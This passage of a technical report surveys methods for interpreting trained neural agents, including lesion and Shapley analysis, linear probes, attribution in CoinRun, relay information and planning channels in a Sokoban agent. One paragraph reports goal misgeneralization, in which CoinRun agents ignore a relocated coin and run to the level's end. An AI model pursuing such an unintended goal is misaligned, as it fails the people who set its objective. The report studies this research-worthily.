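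Lesioning the neurons one at a time suggested that two inputs, neurons −1 and −9, were the most important (the inputs have negative numbers). Removing neuron 0 had almost no effect. But when Fakhar and Hilgetag removed connections one at a time, removing the connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage. Cutting that connection alone ruined the agent's play, while cutting all 11 of the neuron's connections, including that one, did no harm.

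They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, with 16 games for each combination of lesions. Neuron 0 now ranked first, and almost all of its importance came from its connection to itself. Neuron −4 had a large negative value, which came from its connection to neuron 0. Single lesions had not shown that either neuron was important.

Looking at the activity and wiring around these connections solved the puzzle. Neuron 0 is the output for doing nothing. Neuron −4 excites it, and its connection to itself holds it down. The possible combinations are:

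| Neuron 0's connection to itself | Connection from −4 to 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Plays normally |
| Cut | Intact | Mostly does nothing |
| Intact | Cut | Plays normally |
| Cut | Cut | Plays normally |

When only the self-connection was cut, neuron 0 became far too active and outcompeted neuron 4, whose action is one of the agent's most frequent. The agent stopped defending itself. Cutting the connection from −4 as well removed the cause of the problem. Neuroscientists call this pattern a paradoxical lesion effect. It was first found in cats, where a second lesion restored behaviour that the first had disrupted.

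A simplified calculation shows where the signs come from. It scores normal play as 1 and doing nothing as 0, and treats these two connections as the only parts. If the self-connection is restored first, neither connection changes performance. If the connection from −4 is restored first, it lowers performance by 1, and the self-connection then raises it by 1. Averaged over the two orders, the effect is +1/2 for the self-connection and −1/2 for the connection from −4. These add up to zero because the agent plays as well with neither connection as with both.

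The mechanism explains the values of the two connections better than it explains the value of neuron 0 as a whole. Lesioning the neuron cuts both connections at once, which should be harmless, so the neuron's high value must depend on what happens when other neurons are missing too. The published explanation doesn't cover those cases.

Agreement between methods can also mislead when they share the same limitations. Fakhar and Hilgetag measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activity. The lesions that changed these correlations most also tended to reduce the score most, so the two measures seemed to confirm each other. But both measures relied on removing one part at a time, so they shared the limitations of that method. How much a lesion changed the correlations was not related to the Shapley values.

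This was one small agent with a rather wasteful design, since evolution could have deleted the harmful connection instead of adding another to cancel it. But trial-and-error learning often keeps a change that works even when a simpler one would do, so similar arrangements may well be common.

### Larger networks

The method has since been used on networks far larger than those of any evolved forager. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for the filters of Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs. Removing just the 30 filters with the highest values effectively destroyed the network's accuracy.

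Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, extended the analysis to networks with many outputs. They calculated each unit's separate contribution to every output, such as each pixel of a generated image, rather than a single total for the unit. A total would make a unit seem unimportant if it raised one output and lowered another by the same amount, but the separate contributions show both effects.

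They also found that regularisation, which adds a penalty during training, usually on large weights, concentrated the computation in a few important units. In small networks without regularisation, the size of a unit's weights was a poor guide to its Shapley value, but the two were closely related under an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. This is probably because training then shrinks weights that don't improve performance enough to offset the penalty.

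The scores used to evolve agents seldom penalise large weights, so useless ones can survive. A large weight in an evolved agent may therefore be very weak evidence that the connection matters, whereas in a network trained with a strong L1 penalty it is a reasonable first clue.

Dixit and colleagues also studied Mixtral, a language model with built-in groups of units called experts. Each layer has eight experts, and a small network called a router chooses two of them for each token. The 32 layers contain 256 experts, which can be lesioned in about 10⁷⁷ combinations, so the analysis had to sample them. It found experts specific to particular languages. The engineers had set each expert's boundaries but not its function. A high contribution to French text, for example, would not show whether an expert dealt with vocabulary, grammar or spelling.

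These two studies show that researchers can estimate the contributions of parts in very large networks, but none of the networks was an agent that had learned by trial and error. In an agent, every lesion also changes what the network senses afterwards.

### Equal importance, different computations

Fakhar and Hilgetag stress that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes. For example, two units each have a Shapley value of 1/2 whether a task needs both of them or either is enough by itself. In the first case, the units might be combining two pieces of information, while in the second they are copies of each other.

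A measure of interaction can distinguish these cases. It takes the value of the pair as a single part and subtracts the value that each unit has when the other is missing. If the task needs both units, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If either is enough, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated this for every pair of connections in their agent, and the strongest positive interaction was between neuron 0's self-connection and its input from −4. In the simplified version of that pair, the interaction is 0 − 0 − (−1), which is also 1. A pair of units that work together can therefore have the same score as a pair in which one connection cancels the other's harm. Finding out which kind of pair this was required inspecting the agent's wiring and activity.

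The command neurons are a more natural example. Agents with and without position sensors both had a command neuron that was silent in the food zone and active elsewhere, and forcing it on or off had similar effects in both. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues found that the neurons worked differently by moving the food zone from the corner to the middle of the northern wall. The command neuron of the agent with position sensors responded to the agent's coordinates, so the agent kept foraging in the old corner and its score fell almost to zero. The other agent's command neuron responded to meals, so that agent foraged in the new zone.

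In this second agent, eating silenced the neuron. Irregular signals from the rest of the network eventually made it active again, and a connection to itself then kept it active until the next meal. The silence lasted 4.74 steps on average, so the agent kept foraging while it ate often and soon went back to exploring when it found nothing. To test this account, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues replaced the neuron with a random switch that turned off after each meal and turned back on with one probability beside a wall and another elsewhere. With the best pair of probabilities, the agent scored 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved agent, so the switch reproduced most of what the neuron did.

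The irregular signals came partly from the poison scattered around the arena. When all the poison was removed, the neuron no longer kept time properly, so the agent's performance fell by 10% even though the task should have been easier. Even an accurate measure of the neuron's contribution in the usual arena would not have predicted this.

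## What can be inferred from a module's activity?

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues learned what the command neuron controlled by forcing it on and off, and what it responded to by recording when it was active. Researchers can also search one recording for many quantities, while every new combination of lesions requires new runs of the agent. Probes, attribution, information theory and inverse reinforcement learning all start from recorded activity, but they support different kinds of conclusions about function.

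### Probes and their baselines

A linear probe estimates a quantity from a network's activations. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot policies, writes it as:

φ(z) = w·z + b

where z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no question, the probe answers "yes" when φ is above zero. Researchers train it as follows:

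1. Run the agent and record its activations, along with the true value of the quantity at each moment.
2. Set some of the runs aside.
3. Find the w and b that give the smallest error on the other runs, without changing the agent's own weights.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the runs they set aside.

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), a probe could detect from an agent's memory whether the agent had just bumped into something. The agent had learned through reinforcement learning to navigate without vision. It had no collision sensor either, so it must have learned to infer collisions, presumably from moving less far than usual. Ten of the 3,072 neurons, those with the largest weights in the probe, were enough for 96% accuracy.

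An accuracy means little without a baseline. If an agent touches a wall in one step out of ten, a probe that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, corrects for this by calculating:

recovery = (accuracy − m) / (1 − m)

where m is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In the example, a probe with 95% accuracy has a recovery of only 0.5.

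A probe can also learn the answers by itself, with little help from the network. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in a vocabulary a random label and trained probes to produce these labels from the activations of a language network. A probe could succeed only by memorising the labels. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%. A probe with a hidden layer was about as accurate on parts of speech (97.3%) but much more accurate on the random labels (92.8%). Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two accuracies selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used a similar check on probes for an object's colour in six language models. The probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on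 the real labels, which would have suggested that the colour information was readable, but they did at least as well on shuffled labels.

Even a selective probe may detect information that did not come from training. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) studied a network that builds molecules step by step and learns from a score for how drug-like they are. Probes could read many chemical properties from its activations, but they did essentially as well on a network with the same architecture and random weights. For drug-likeness, the difference was at most 0.005. The properties were readable because of how the network received and combined its inputs. For a self-organised module, the untrained network is probably the most important baseline, because comparing the two separates what formed during training from what was there at the start.

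With suitable baselines, a probe can show whether an agent tracks the state of its task when the score does not. In one of Allchin's tasks, an agent and its environment produced a string of 0s and 1s. At each step, the agent chose the symbol with probability one half, and otherwise the environment drew it at random. The agent received a reward at the end if the number of 1s was even, so it had to track whether the count so far was odd or even. Agents trained with a weak algorithm reached 66% of the best achievable score, which was no better than random play, and the probe could not read the parity from them. A stronger algorithm raised the score to about 80%, and the probe's accuracy rose to between 13 and 20 points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Allchin then tested 103 new tasks in which, again, no symbol ever leads from two different states to the same state. The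 probe failed in 86 of them, usually in agents that also scored badly. Agents occasionally earned a high reward without tracking the state, so a good score doesn't prove that an agent has a module for tracking it.

### Information that the network does not use

Suppose unit A sets an agent's speed and registers the level of shade with random noise. The activity of another unit, B, is exactly 0.01 times the shade level, but nothing in the network uses B's output. An ordinary probe for shade will give B a weight of 100 and A a weight of zero, because B has no noise. The probe will predict the shade level perfectly, but from a unit that has no influence on the agent.

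A penalty on large weights would help here, because it would discourage the weight of 100 and make the probe rely mostly on A. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports a similar pattern in trained networks. Changing the activations along the direction found by an ordinary probe had almost no effect on the output. Changing them along the direction found by a probe with a well-chosen penalty mostly changed the output as expected, although that probe's reading error was more than ten times larger. The most accurate probe can therefore be a worse guide to what the network uses than a less accurate one.

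Other networks show the same gap between readable and useful information. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studied a recurrent network that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising an internal state. The network learned from correct solutions, not by trial and error. On Sudoku, probes could tell with about 90% accuracy whether the current solution broke a rule. Switching off the whole state lowered accuracy by 19.3%, but removing the directions the probes had found did no more harm than removing random ones, so the probes had not found the part of the state that mattered.

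A failed probe doesn't rule out a causal role either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a network that counts objects in images and found middle-layer activations that influenced the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. The corresponding activations in the final layer revealed the count clearly but had no influence on the answer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe can also miss information that is present in a more complicated form.

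Researchers who looked for plans in agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban therefore combined probes with interventions. In some agents, interventions confirm what the correlations suggested. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes agents that typically took about 250 steps to settle on a solution, but only about 50 if they started with the memory state they would eventually reach. A correlation analysis had identified certain dimensions of that state. The agents kept the full speedup when all the other dimensions were randomised, and lost it when only these were randomised.

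### Tuning, and a virtual rodent

Researchers can also study the tuning of single units, as Jonas and Kording did with transistors. *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration* (Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues, 2022) compared tuning in mice and artificial agents that had to move an object to the centre of an arena. It looked for units tuned to state value, the reward an agent can expect from its current position, with later rewards counting for less. Across 1,620 versions of the agent, those with more units tuned to state value, and more tuned to the choice of movement, tended to perform better.

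The proportion of neurons that appear tuned to a variable also has to be compared with the proportion expected by chance. Of the neurons in the mouse brain that responded to the object's position, 22.9% met the criterion for encoding state value, but Suhaimi and colleagues calculated that 17.9% would have met it by chance. The evidence for neurons that encode the choice of movement was stronger, at 17.4% compared with 5.6% by chance.

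Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, applied methods like these to a whole agent. Their simulated rat had 38 joints or tendons to control, a camera on its head, and senses for touch, balance and the position of its body. A single network learned four tasks by reinforcement learning:

- running along a corridor and jumping over gaps
- collecting blue orbs in a maze
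- climbing out of a hilly bowl
- touching an orb with a forepaw and touching it again 800 milliseconds later, give or take 100.

(For the bowl, which was harder to learn, the agent also received weak guidance from another agent trained on that task alone.) Only what the main agent saw and felt indicated which task it was doing.

The network had a recurrent "core", which learned to estimate future reward, and one to three recurrent "policy" layers, which produced the movements. The policy layers received the core's output, but their training did not change the core's weights.

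Merel and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to find out what each part represented. They sorted the agent's behaviour into 50 clusters and calculated the average activity of a layer during each one. They made one table of how similar this activity was for every pair of clusters, and another of how similar the movements were. If a layer represents leg movements, two behaviours with similar leg movements should produce similar activity, so the tables should match.

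The policy layers matched fast movements best, and the core matched slow movements better than fast ones. The core's activity differed greatly between tasks, while the policy layers reused similar activity when the same movement, such as running, occurred in several tasks. This reuse was greater in networks with only one policy layer. No layer, including those closest to the output, strongly represented the forces that moved the body.

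Merel and colleagues tested this account on the orb-touching task in two trained agents. Fixing 64 neurons of the last policy layer at their average activity disrupted a spinning jump that one agent used to reach the orbs. When they did the same to core neurons that were active during the jump, the agent could still jump but sometimes missed the orb. They also replaced a layer's activity with its usual pattern during a spin. In the policy layers, this sometimes made the agent spin, most reliably near the output. In the core, it rarely caused a spin and instead produced short dashes.

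These results support a division of labour in which the core tracks the task and the policy layers produce movements. But the designers had created that division by training the core to predict reward and the policy layers to act. Merel and colleagues treat this as a check on their methods, since the analysis recovered a difference they knew was there. They consider Jonas and Kording's failure with the microprocessor partly misleading, because neuroscientists developed these methods for brains that sense and act. The rodent is a fairer test, but also an easier one, because the analysis distinguished parts whose boundaries and training signals were already known. It did not find self-organised modules within those parts or explain how any layer calculates a movement.

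### Attribution: which activity led to this output?

Researchers using a probe choose a quantity and look for it in the activations. Attribution starts with one of the network's outputs for a single input and divides it among the activations that led to it. The simplest way is to multiply each activation by the slope of the output, which is how much the output changes per small change in that activation. This can fail badly. Suppose an output rises from 0 as an activation a increases from 0 to 1, then stays constant. If a is 2, a slight change has no effect, so the activation gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if a were 0.

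The method of integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope over the whole way from zero to the actual activations:

attribution of unit i = aᵢ × (average slope for unit i from 0 to a)

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, so the unit's attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is all of the output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the output when all the activations are zero.

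In 2020, a group of researchers used this method on an agent that played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and pits to collect a coin at the right end of each randomly generated level. The agent saw one small image at a time and had no memory. After about two billion steps of reinforcement learning, it failed only about 1 level in 200. Its network output a probability for each action and a value estimate, roughly the probability of reaching the coin.

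The researchers attributed the value estimate to the channels in the third of five convolutional layers. They summarised the attributions as a few recurring patterns, most of which corresponded to a single channel. They labelled each pattern by looking at the parts of the game images that activated it most. The patterns included ones for buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the value estimate, and buzzsaws lowered it.

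This helped explain some of the agent's errors. At one point, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin pattern. At another point, it fell from 94% to 85% when the agent's crouching figure activated the buzzsaw pattern.

To test the labels, the researchers edited the weights of the next layer so that it no longer received one of the patterns. If the buzzsaw label was right, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play normally. They tried each agent on 10,000 levels and counted the failures by cause:

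| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw pattern | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy pattern | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits had the predicted effects and hardly any others. (Enemies can turn round, which may explain the rise in the fourth column.) The edits also showed that the account was incomplete. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, buzzsaws caused it to fail on 32.2% of levels, far more than for the edited agent. The edited agent must have had another way to detect them.

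The labels also depended on varied training. On average, two researchers judged about 84% of the patterns interpretable in agents trained on 100,000 levels, and 20% in agents trained on 100 levels. These judgements were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on.

The main weakness of attribution is that it easily produces plausible pictures that are hard to prove wrong. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter to an agent. It found that their explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify, and concluded that the maps are better for exploring than for explaining. Attribution values can also be ambiguous. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every CoinRun level. A network could add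 1% to its value estimate for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The total would be the same, but the wall would raise the estimate in the first case and lower it in the second.

### What followed the CoinRun study

Later work on the same game showed that a coin detector reveals little about what an agent is pursuing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on a similar version of the game, then moved the coin to random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated this and found that agents could cope with coins anywhere if they had trained with coins at random positions in the last fifth of the level. An agent can have a channel that responds to coins, and a value estimate that rises when that channel responds, because coins signal that the end of the level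 is near.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified 11 channels that tracked the position of a piece of cheese in a maze. Editing them made the agent head for a square the researchers had chosen. In 13 by 13 mazes, the path to that square had an average probability score of 0.647 when one channel was edited and 0.695 when all 11 were. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have had other ways to track it, and the edits, as with the buzzsaws, had confirmed only part of the mechanism.

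Researchers now often use attribution to find candidates and interventions to decide which to keep. *MechRL* (2026) uses a variant of integrated gradients to score the connections inside a network and list candidates, and a trained agent then selects the ones that a behaviour needs. For nine of ten behaviours, the agent's selections reproduced the behaviour at least as well as the same number of top-scoring connections. The agent kept some low-scoring connections that the behaviour turned out to depend on. However, studies still commonly rely on attribution maps alone. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared these maps for five CoinRun agents trained on only ten levels, far fewer than the agents of 2020 needed before their patterns became easy to interpret.

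### Measuring the information that passes through

Information theory measures relationships without assuming that they are linear. The entropy of a variable is the uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If an agent spends half its time in the shade, the entropy of "shade or light" is 1 bit. The mutual information between two variables is the amount that one reveals about the other:

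I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two together. If a unit is active in the shade and at no other time, all three entropies are 1 bit, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the unit switches on and off at random, the joint entropy is 2 bits and the mutual information is 0. A unit that is active only in medium light might have no correlation with brightness at all, but it would still have mutual information with it.

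By itself, mutual information has the same weakness as a probe, since a unit can carry information that the network never uses. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore count only information that a group of units shares with both the input and the output. They divide a hidden layer into a candidate group, R, and the remaining units, O. The relay information of the group, in a form equivalent to theirs, is:

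relay information = I(input; output | O) − I(input; output | O, R)

The bar means "given". The first term is the information the input and output still share once the activity of O is known. The second is the information they still share once the activity of R is known as well. The difference is the information that passes through R and is not available from O.

A layer of 20 units has about a million possible groups. Hintze and Adami use a faster search:

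1. Put all the units in R.
2. Try moving each unit to O, and calculate the relay information that R would have left.
3. Permanently move the unit whose removal costs the least.
4. Repeat until R is empty. A unit's importance depends on how much information R has lost by the time the unit leaves.

This takes 210 calculations. It took about 30 seconds on a desktop computer, compared with 24 hours for testing every group. Fewer than 0.9% of the possible groups carried more information than the ones this method found.

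To test the method, Hintze and Adami built a network of known function. They trained ten networks with two hidden units each, one network for each handwritten digit, and then joined them into a network with 20 hidden units. They also trained a network of the same size on all ten digits in the usual way. In the combined network, the method correctly identified the two units responsible for each digit. In the ordinary network, the information about each digit was spread over many units in no obvious pattern, and many units that carried information were not essential because others carried the same information.

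They then knocked out groups of units. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in the damage in the combined network, and at least 45% in the ordinary one. The method was therefore less informative in the ordinary network, which is the kind researchers would need it for.

Redundancy is the main reason for caution. Suppose units A and B both copy a light sensor, but only A has a connection to the output. Either unit's activity reveals the input, so neither seems to add anything once the other's is known. The formula therefore gives each unit a relay information of zero when the other is in O, and nothing in the search favours keeping A, even though only A can affect the output. A lesion would show which unit the output depends on. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that the search may choose arbitrarily between redundant groups. They expected such groups to be uncommon, but the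 groups may well be common in agents that learn by trial and error.

The method also reduced each activation to one of two values, so it could miss information carried by smaller differences in activation. Hintze and Adami tested it on networks that learned from correct answers and had a single hidden layer. Applying the method to agents with memory would require a way to follow information from one step to the next.

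### Treating activity as a series of choices

Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021) apply the inverse method to the neurons in a network. They treat each neuron as an agent with two actions, firing and staying silent. Its environment is the other neurons and the network's external input. The reward is a number for each state of the network that expresses how useful that state is for whatever the network does, and the network does not receive it as a signal.

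Chalk and colleagues assume that the neurons together maximise:

L = ⟨r(σ, x)⟩ − λ Σ I(σᵢ; σ₋ᵢ, x)

Here σ is the state of all the neurons, x is the external input, r is the unknown reward and ⟨ ⟩ means the average over time. The sum adds up, over all neurons, the mutual information between each neuron's response, σᵢ, and everything it could respond to, namely the other neurons, σ₋ᵢ, and the input. This is a coding penalty, and λ sets its size. Because of the penalty, a neuron should respond strongly to a difference only if a lot of reward depends on it, so the strength of the response shows how much reward depends on that difference.

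For a network without external input, the reward follows directly from how often each state occurs:

r(σ) = k Σ log [p(σᵢ | σ₋ᵢ) / p(σᵢ)] + C

where k and C are constants that don't affect which states are better than others. Take two neurons that each fire half the time and are in the same state 90% of the time. When they agree, each ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. When they disagree, each is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Using natural logarithms, with k = 1 and C = 0, agreement has a reward of 1.18 and disagreement −3.22. The method concludes that the pair's function is to agree. When there is an external input, a computer has to search for the reward under which the observed responses are most likely.

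Chalk and colleagues tried this on three small simulated networks. The first had eight neurons and an input with two possible values. They optimised it so that exactly two neurons fired for one value and six for the other, then inferred the reward from its activity without assuming anything about the reward's form. The inferred rewards fell into two clusters, and the higher cluster contained exactly the intended states.

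The second network had seven neurons and seven input pixels, and its task was to encode whether at least four pixels were active. Each neuron's activity changed smoothly as more pixels became active, so the threshold was not visible in its tuning, but it was clear in the inferred reward.

The third network had 12 neurons in a ring and was rewarded when exactly four neighbouring neurons were active at once. Chalk and colleagues had to simplify the calculation for this network, because the number of states doubles with every extra neuron. With this simplification, the data no longer determined a unique reward, so they had to assume something about its form. They tried three assumptions: that few states have any reward, that the reward depends on pairs of neurons, and that it depends only on how many neurons are active. The rewards inferred under all three fit the true reward reasonably well,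 but only those from the first two correctly predicted how the network would behave with a higher coding cost.

So several rewards can fit the same activity, and one way to choose between them is to predict what happens under new conditions. For example, the method can predict how the first network should behave once it has adapted to losing a neuron. Testing this prediction on a trained agent would mean training it again, because an agent can't adapt if its weights no longer change.

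Better mathematics can't remove every ambiguity about an agent's reward. *CoinRun* (2023) describes two rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. While the coin is always at the right-hand end, both fit the agent's behaviour equally well. Recordings from a module inside the agent would be just as ambiguous, because they would contain no situation in which the two rewards differ. Chalk and colleagues accept that researchers may have to record a network in several environments to infer its full reward.

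They also acknowledge that the results could be misleading if a network is only approximately optimal. Their test networks satisfied the assumption of optimality because they had optimised each one for the objective they later inferred. Agents that learn by trial and error often don't satisfy it. In Fakhar and Hilgetag's Space Invaders agent, one connection did harm that another cancelled. The method would have to find a reward that made this arrangement the best possible, so the module's inferred purpose would partly reflect an accident of evolution. The method also requires neurons to respond with some randomness, because it works with probabilities of firing, but units in most trained agents always give the same output for the same inputs.

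### Which sense of function each method addresses

The invented foraging agent from the beginning of this report shows how the answers differ. It learned to slow down in the shade because it lost points in the light, and the researchers are studying it in an arena where all the food is in the shade.

| Method | What it could find there | Sense of function |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The group's activity predicts shade, and also food | Representation, if the agent uses the information |
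| Attribution | The group is lowering the agent's speed at this moment | Contribution to one output |
| Relay information | Information about shade reaches the speed signal through the group | Representation, with some evidence of use |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Slowing down in the shade is rewarded, or slowing down near food is | Purpose, which resembles origin |

Attribution measures a group's contribution to an output, not to the score. A group that slows the agent down could be helping or harming it, and only a lesion or a similar test would show which.

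Inverse reinforcement learning seems to come closest to explaining why training kept the group, but neither the agent's current activity nor its final weights can prove how the group originated. In this arena, a reward for being near food and a reward for being in the shade fit the activity equally well, but it was a penalty for light that shaped the group.

None of the four methods identifies the computation. To discover the running average and the threshold, researchers would have to follow the signals through the group's connections from one step to the next.

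## How completely has the inside of one trained agent been explained?

Researchers have traced signals step by step through much of one agent trained by reinforcement learning, a network with 1.29 million weights that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent behaved as though it planned ahead, and they wanted to find out how.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player moves around a grid of floor and walls and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and 8 by 8 squares inside the outer walls. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step. It gains 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking one off, and gains 10 for finishing. If it solves a level in 30 steps and never takes a box off a target, it earns 4 + 10 − 3 =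 11 points.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, designed the network without a planning procedure and relied on ordinary reinforcement learning to produce one. "Model-free" means the agent has no built-in model of the game for predicting the results of its moves. The version that later researchers studied has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. The top layer's output returns to the first layer at the start of the next run.

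The layers are convolutional, and each has 32 channels with one activation per square of the board. To update a square, a layer combines the activations on that square and its eight neighbours, using 3 by 3 filters called kernels. The update is:

c = f·c′ + i·j

h = o·tanh(c)

Here c′ is the old content of a memory cell, c is the new content and h is the output. The kernels calculate f, i, j and o from the board, another layer and the layer's own earlier output. f sets how much of the old memory to keep, i and j set what to add, and o sets how strongly and with which sign the result appears in the output. The three layers have 96 output maps in total.

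Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of this design and made it public. Giving the agent six extra steps to process the board before its first move in each level raised its success rate by 4.7 percentage points. Without the extra steps, the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost points for every step. Most of these circles began within the first five steps of a level, and the extra steps eliminated about 75% of those early circles. The researchers also trained versions that lost fewer points for standing still than for moving, and these versions stood still instead of making many of the circles. The circles therefore seem to have given the network time to compute.

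The agent's behaviour could not show whether it was planning, because extra time should help an agent that plans in this way, but might also help one that has learned good rules of thumb and needs several runs to apply them.

### Reading a plan from the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own network of the same design and looked for a plan inside it. They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, and they trained probes to answer two questions about each square:

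- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square?

The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The right answer depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers recorded 3,000 complete episodes and labelled the squares afterwards. Each probe read only the 32 memory cells that one layer had for the square, so with five possible answers it needed 160 weights.

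A probe could get part of the answer from the board alone, since nobody can push a box away from a wall, for instance. Bush and colleagues therefore trained similar probes on the raw board, and the probes on the network's memory did far better in all three layers. When they gave both kinds of probe the eight surrounding squares as well, the raw-board probes improved considerably but the memory probes hardly improved, apparently because the network had already gathered the relevant information at each square.

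When the probes' predictions were drawn on the board as arrows, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing. Several paths grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, an obvious but impossible route appeared first and was then replaced by a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues found these patterns by looking at examples, but they also measured the plans' quality over 1,000 episodes. When they held the agent still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves steadily improved.

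To find out whether the plan guided the agent, they built levels with a short route and a long one. In half of them the choice was about the agent's own path, and in the other half it was about a box. They designed 25 levels of each type and reflected and rotated them to make 200. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the memory cells along that route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size:

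| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, perhaps because disturbing the short route was sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The trained probes worked much better, which is good evidence that the agent uses the information they read, though this evidence comes from simple levels made for the purpose.

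Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box movements predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They then tried to redirect boxes by changing the activations that this probe read. In 82.5% of cases, they could make the box go in at least one of the three other directions. They could redirect the agent's own movements in only 20.7% of cases.

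The probes also helped explain why the agent walked in circles. When it began a circle, its plan scored 51% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes. The plan also improved faster during circles than at other times.

### Sorting the channels

A probe mixes 32 or more activations, so it can't show how the network stores the plan or builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the public network and found that they didn't need probes, because many single channels were already maps of future moves. If a "down" channel is strongly active at a square, a box that comes to that square will be pushed down. The maps were not obvious at first because many were shifted by a square or two relative to the board, and some used negative activations to mean "yes".

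The designers had fixed the number and shape of the channels, but nobody had assigned a direction to any of them. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | What their activity shows |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent's future steps in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
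| Next action, local | 4 | The next move, at the agent's square |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The next move, across the whole board |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could identify |

They call the 59 channels in the first three groups path channels. To test whether these channels store the plan, they used a lesion that removed only a channel's memory. At each step, they set the channel's previous value to zero and let the network calculate its new value from the board and the other channels. The channel could still respond to the current position but could no longer carry information over from earlier moves.

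On levels of medium difficulty, lesioning the path channels this way cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while lesioning the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Part of the difference could have arisen because there are more path channels, so the researchers also lesioned random sets of 37 path channels. The solve rate still fell by 41.3%, about four times as much as for the 37 non-path channels. These results support the division into path channels and the rest. They don't test the individual labels, since they would be the same if every "left" channel were really a "right" channel.

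Interventions tested the labels more directly. At 10,000 moments in the game, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations of a group of channels in a way that should make the agent choose a different move:

| Channels changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, pooled | 99.7% |
| Next action, local | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |

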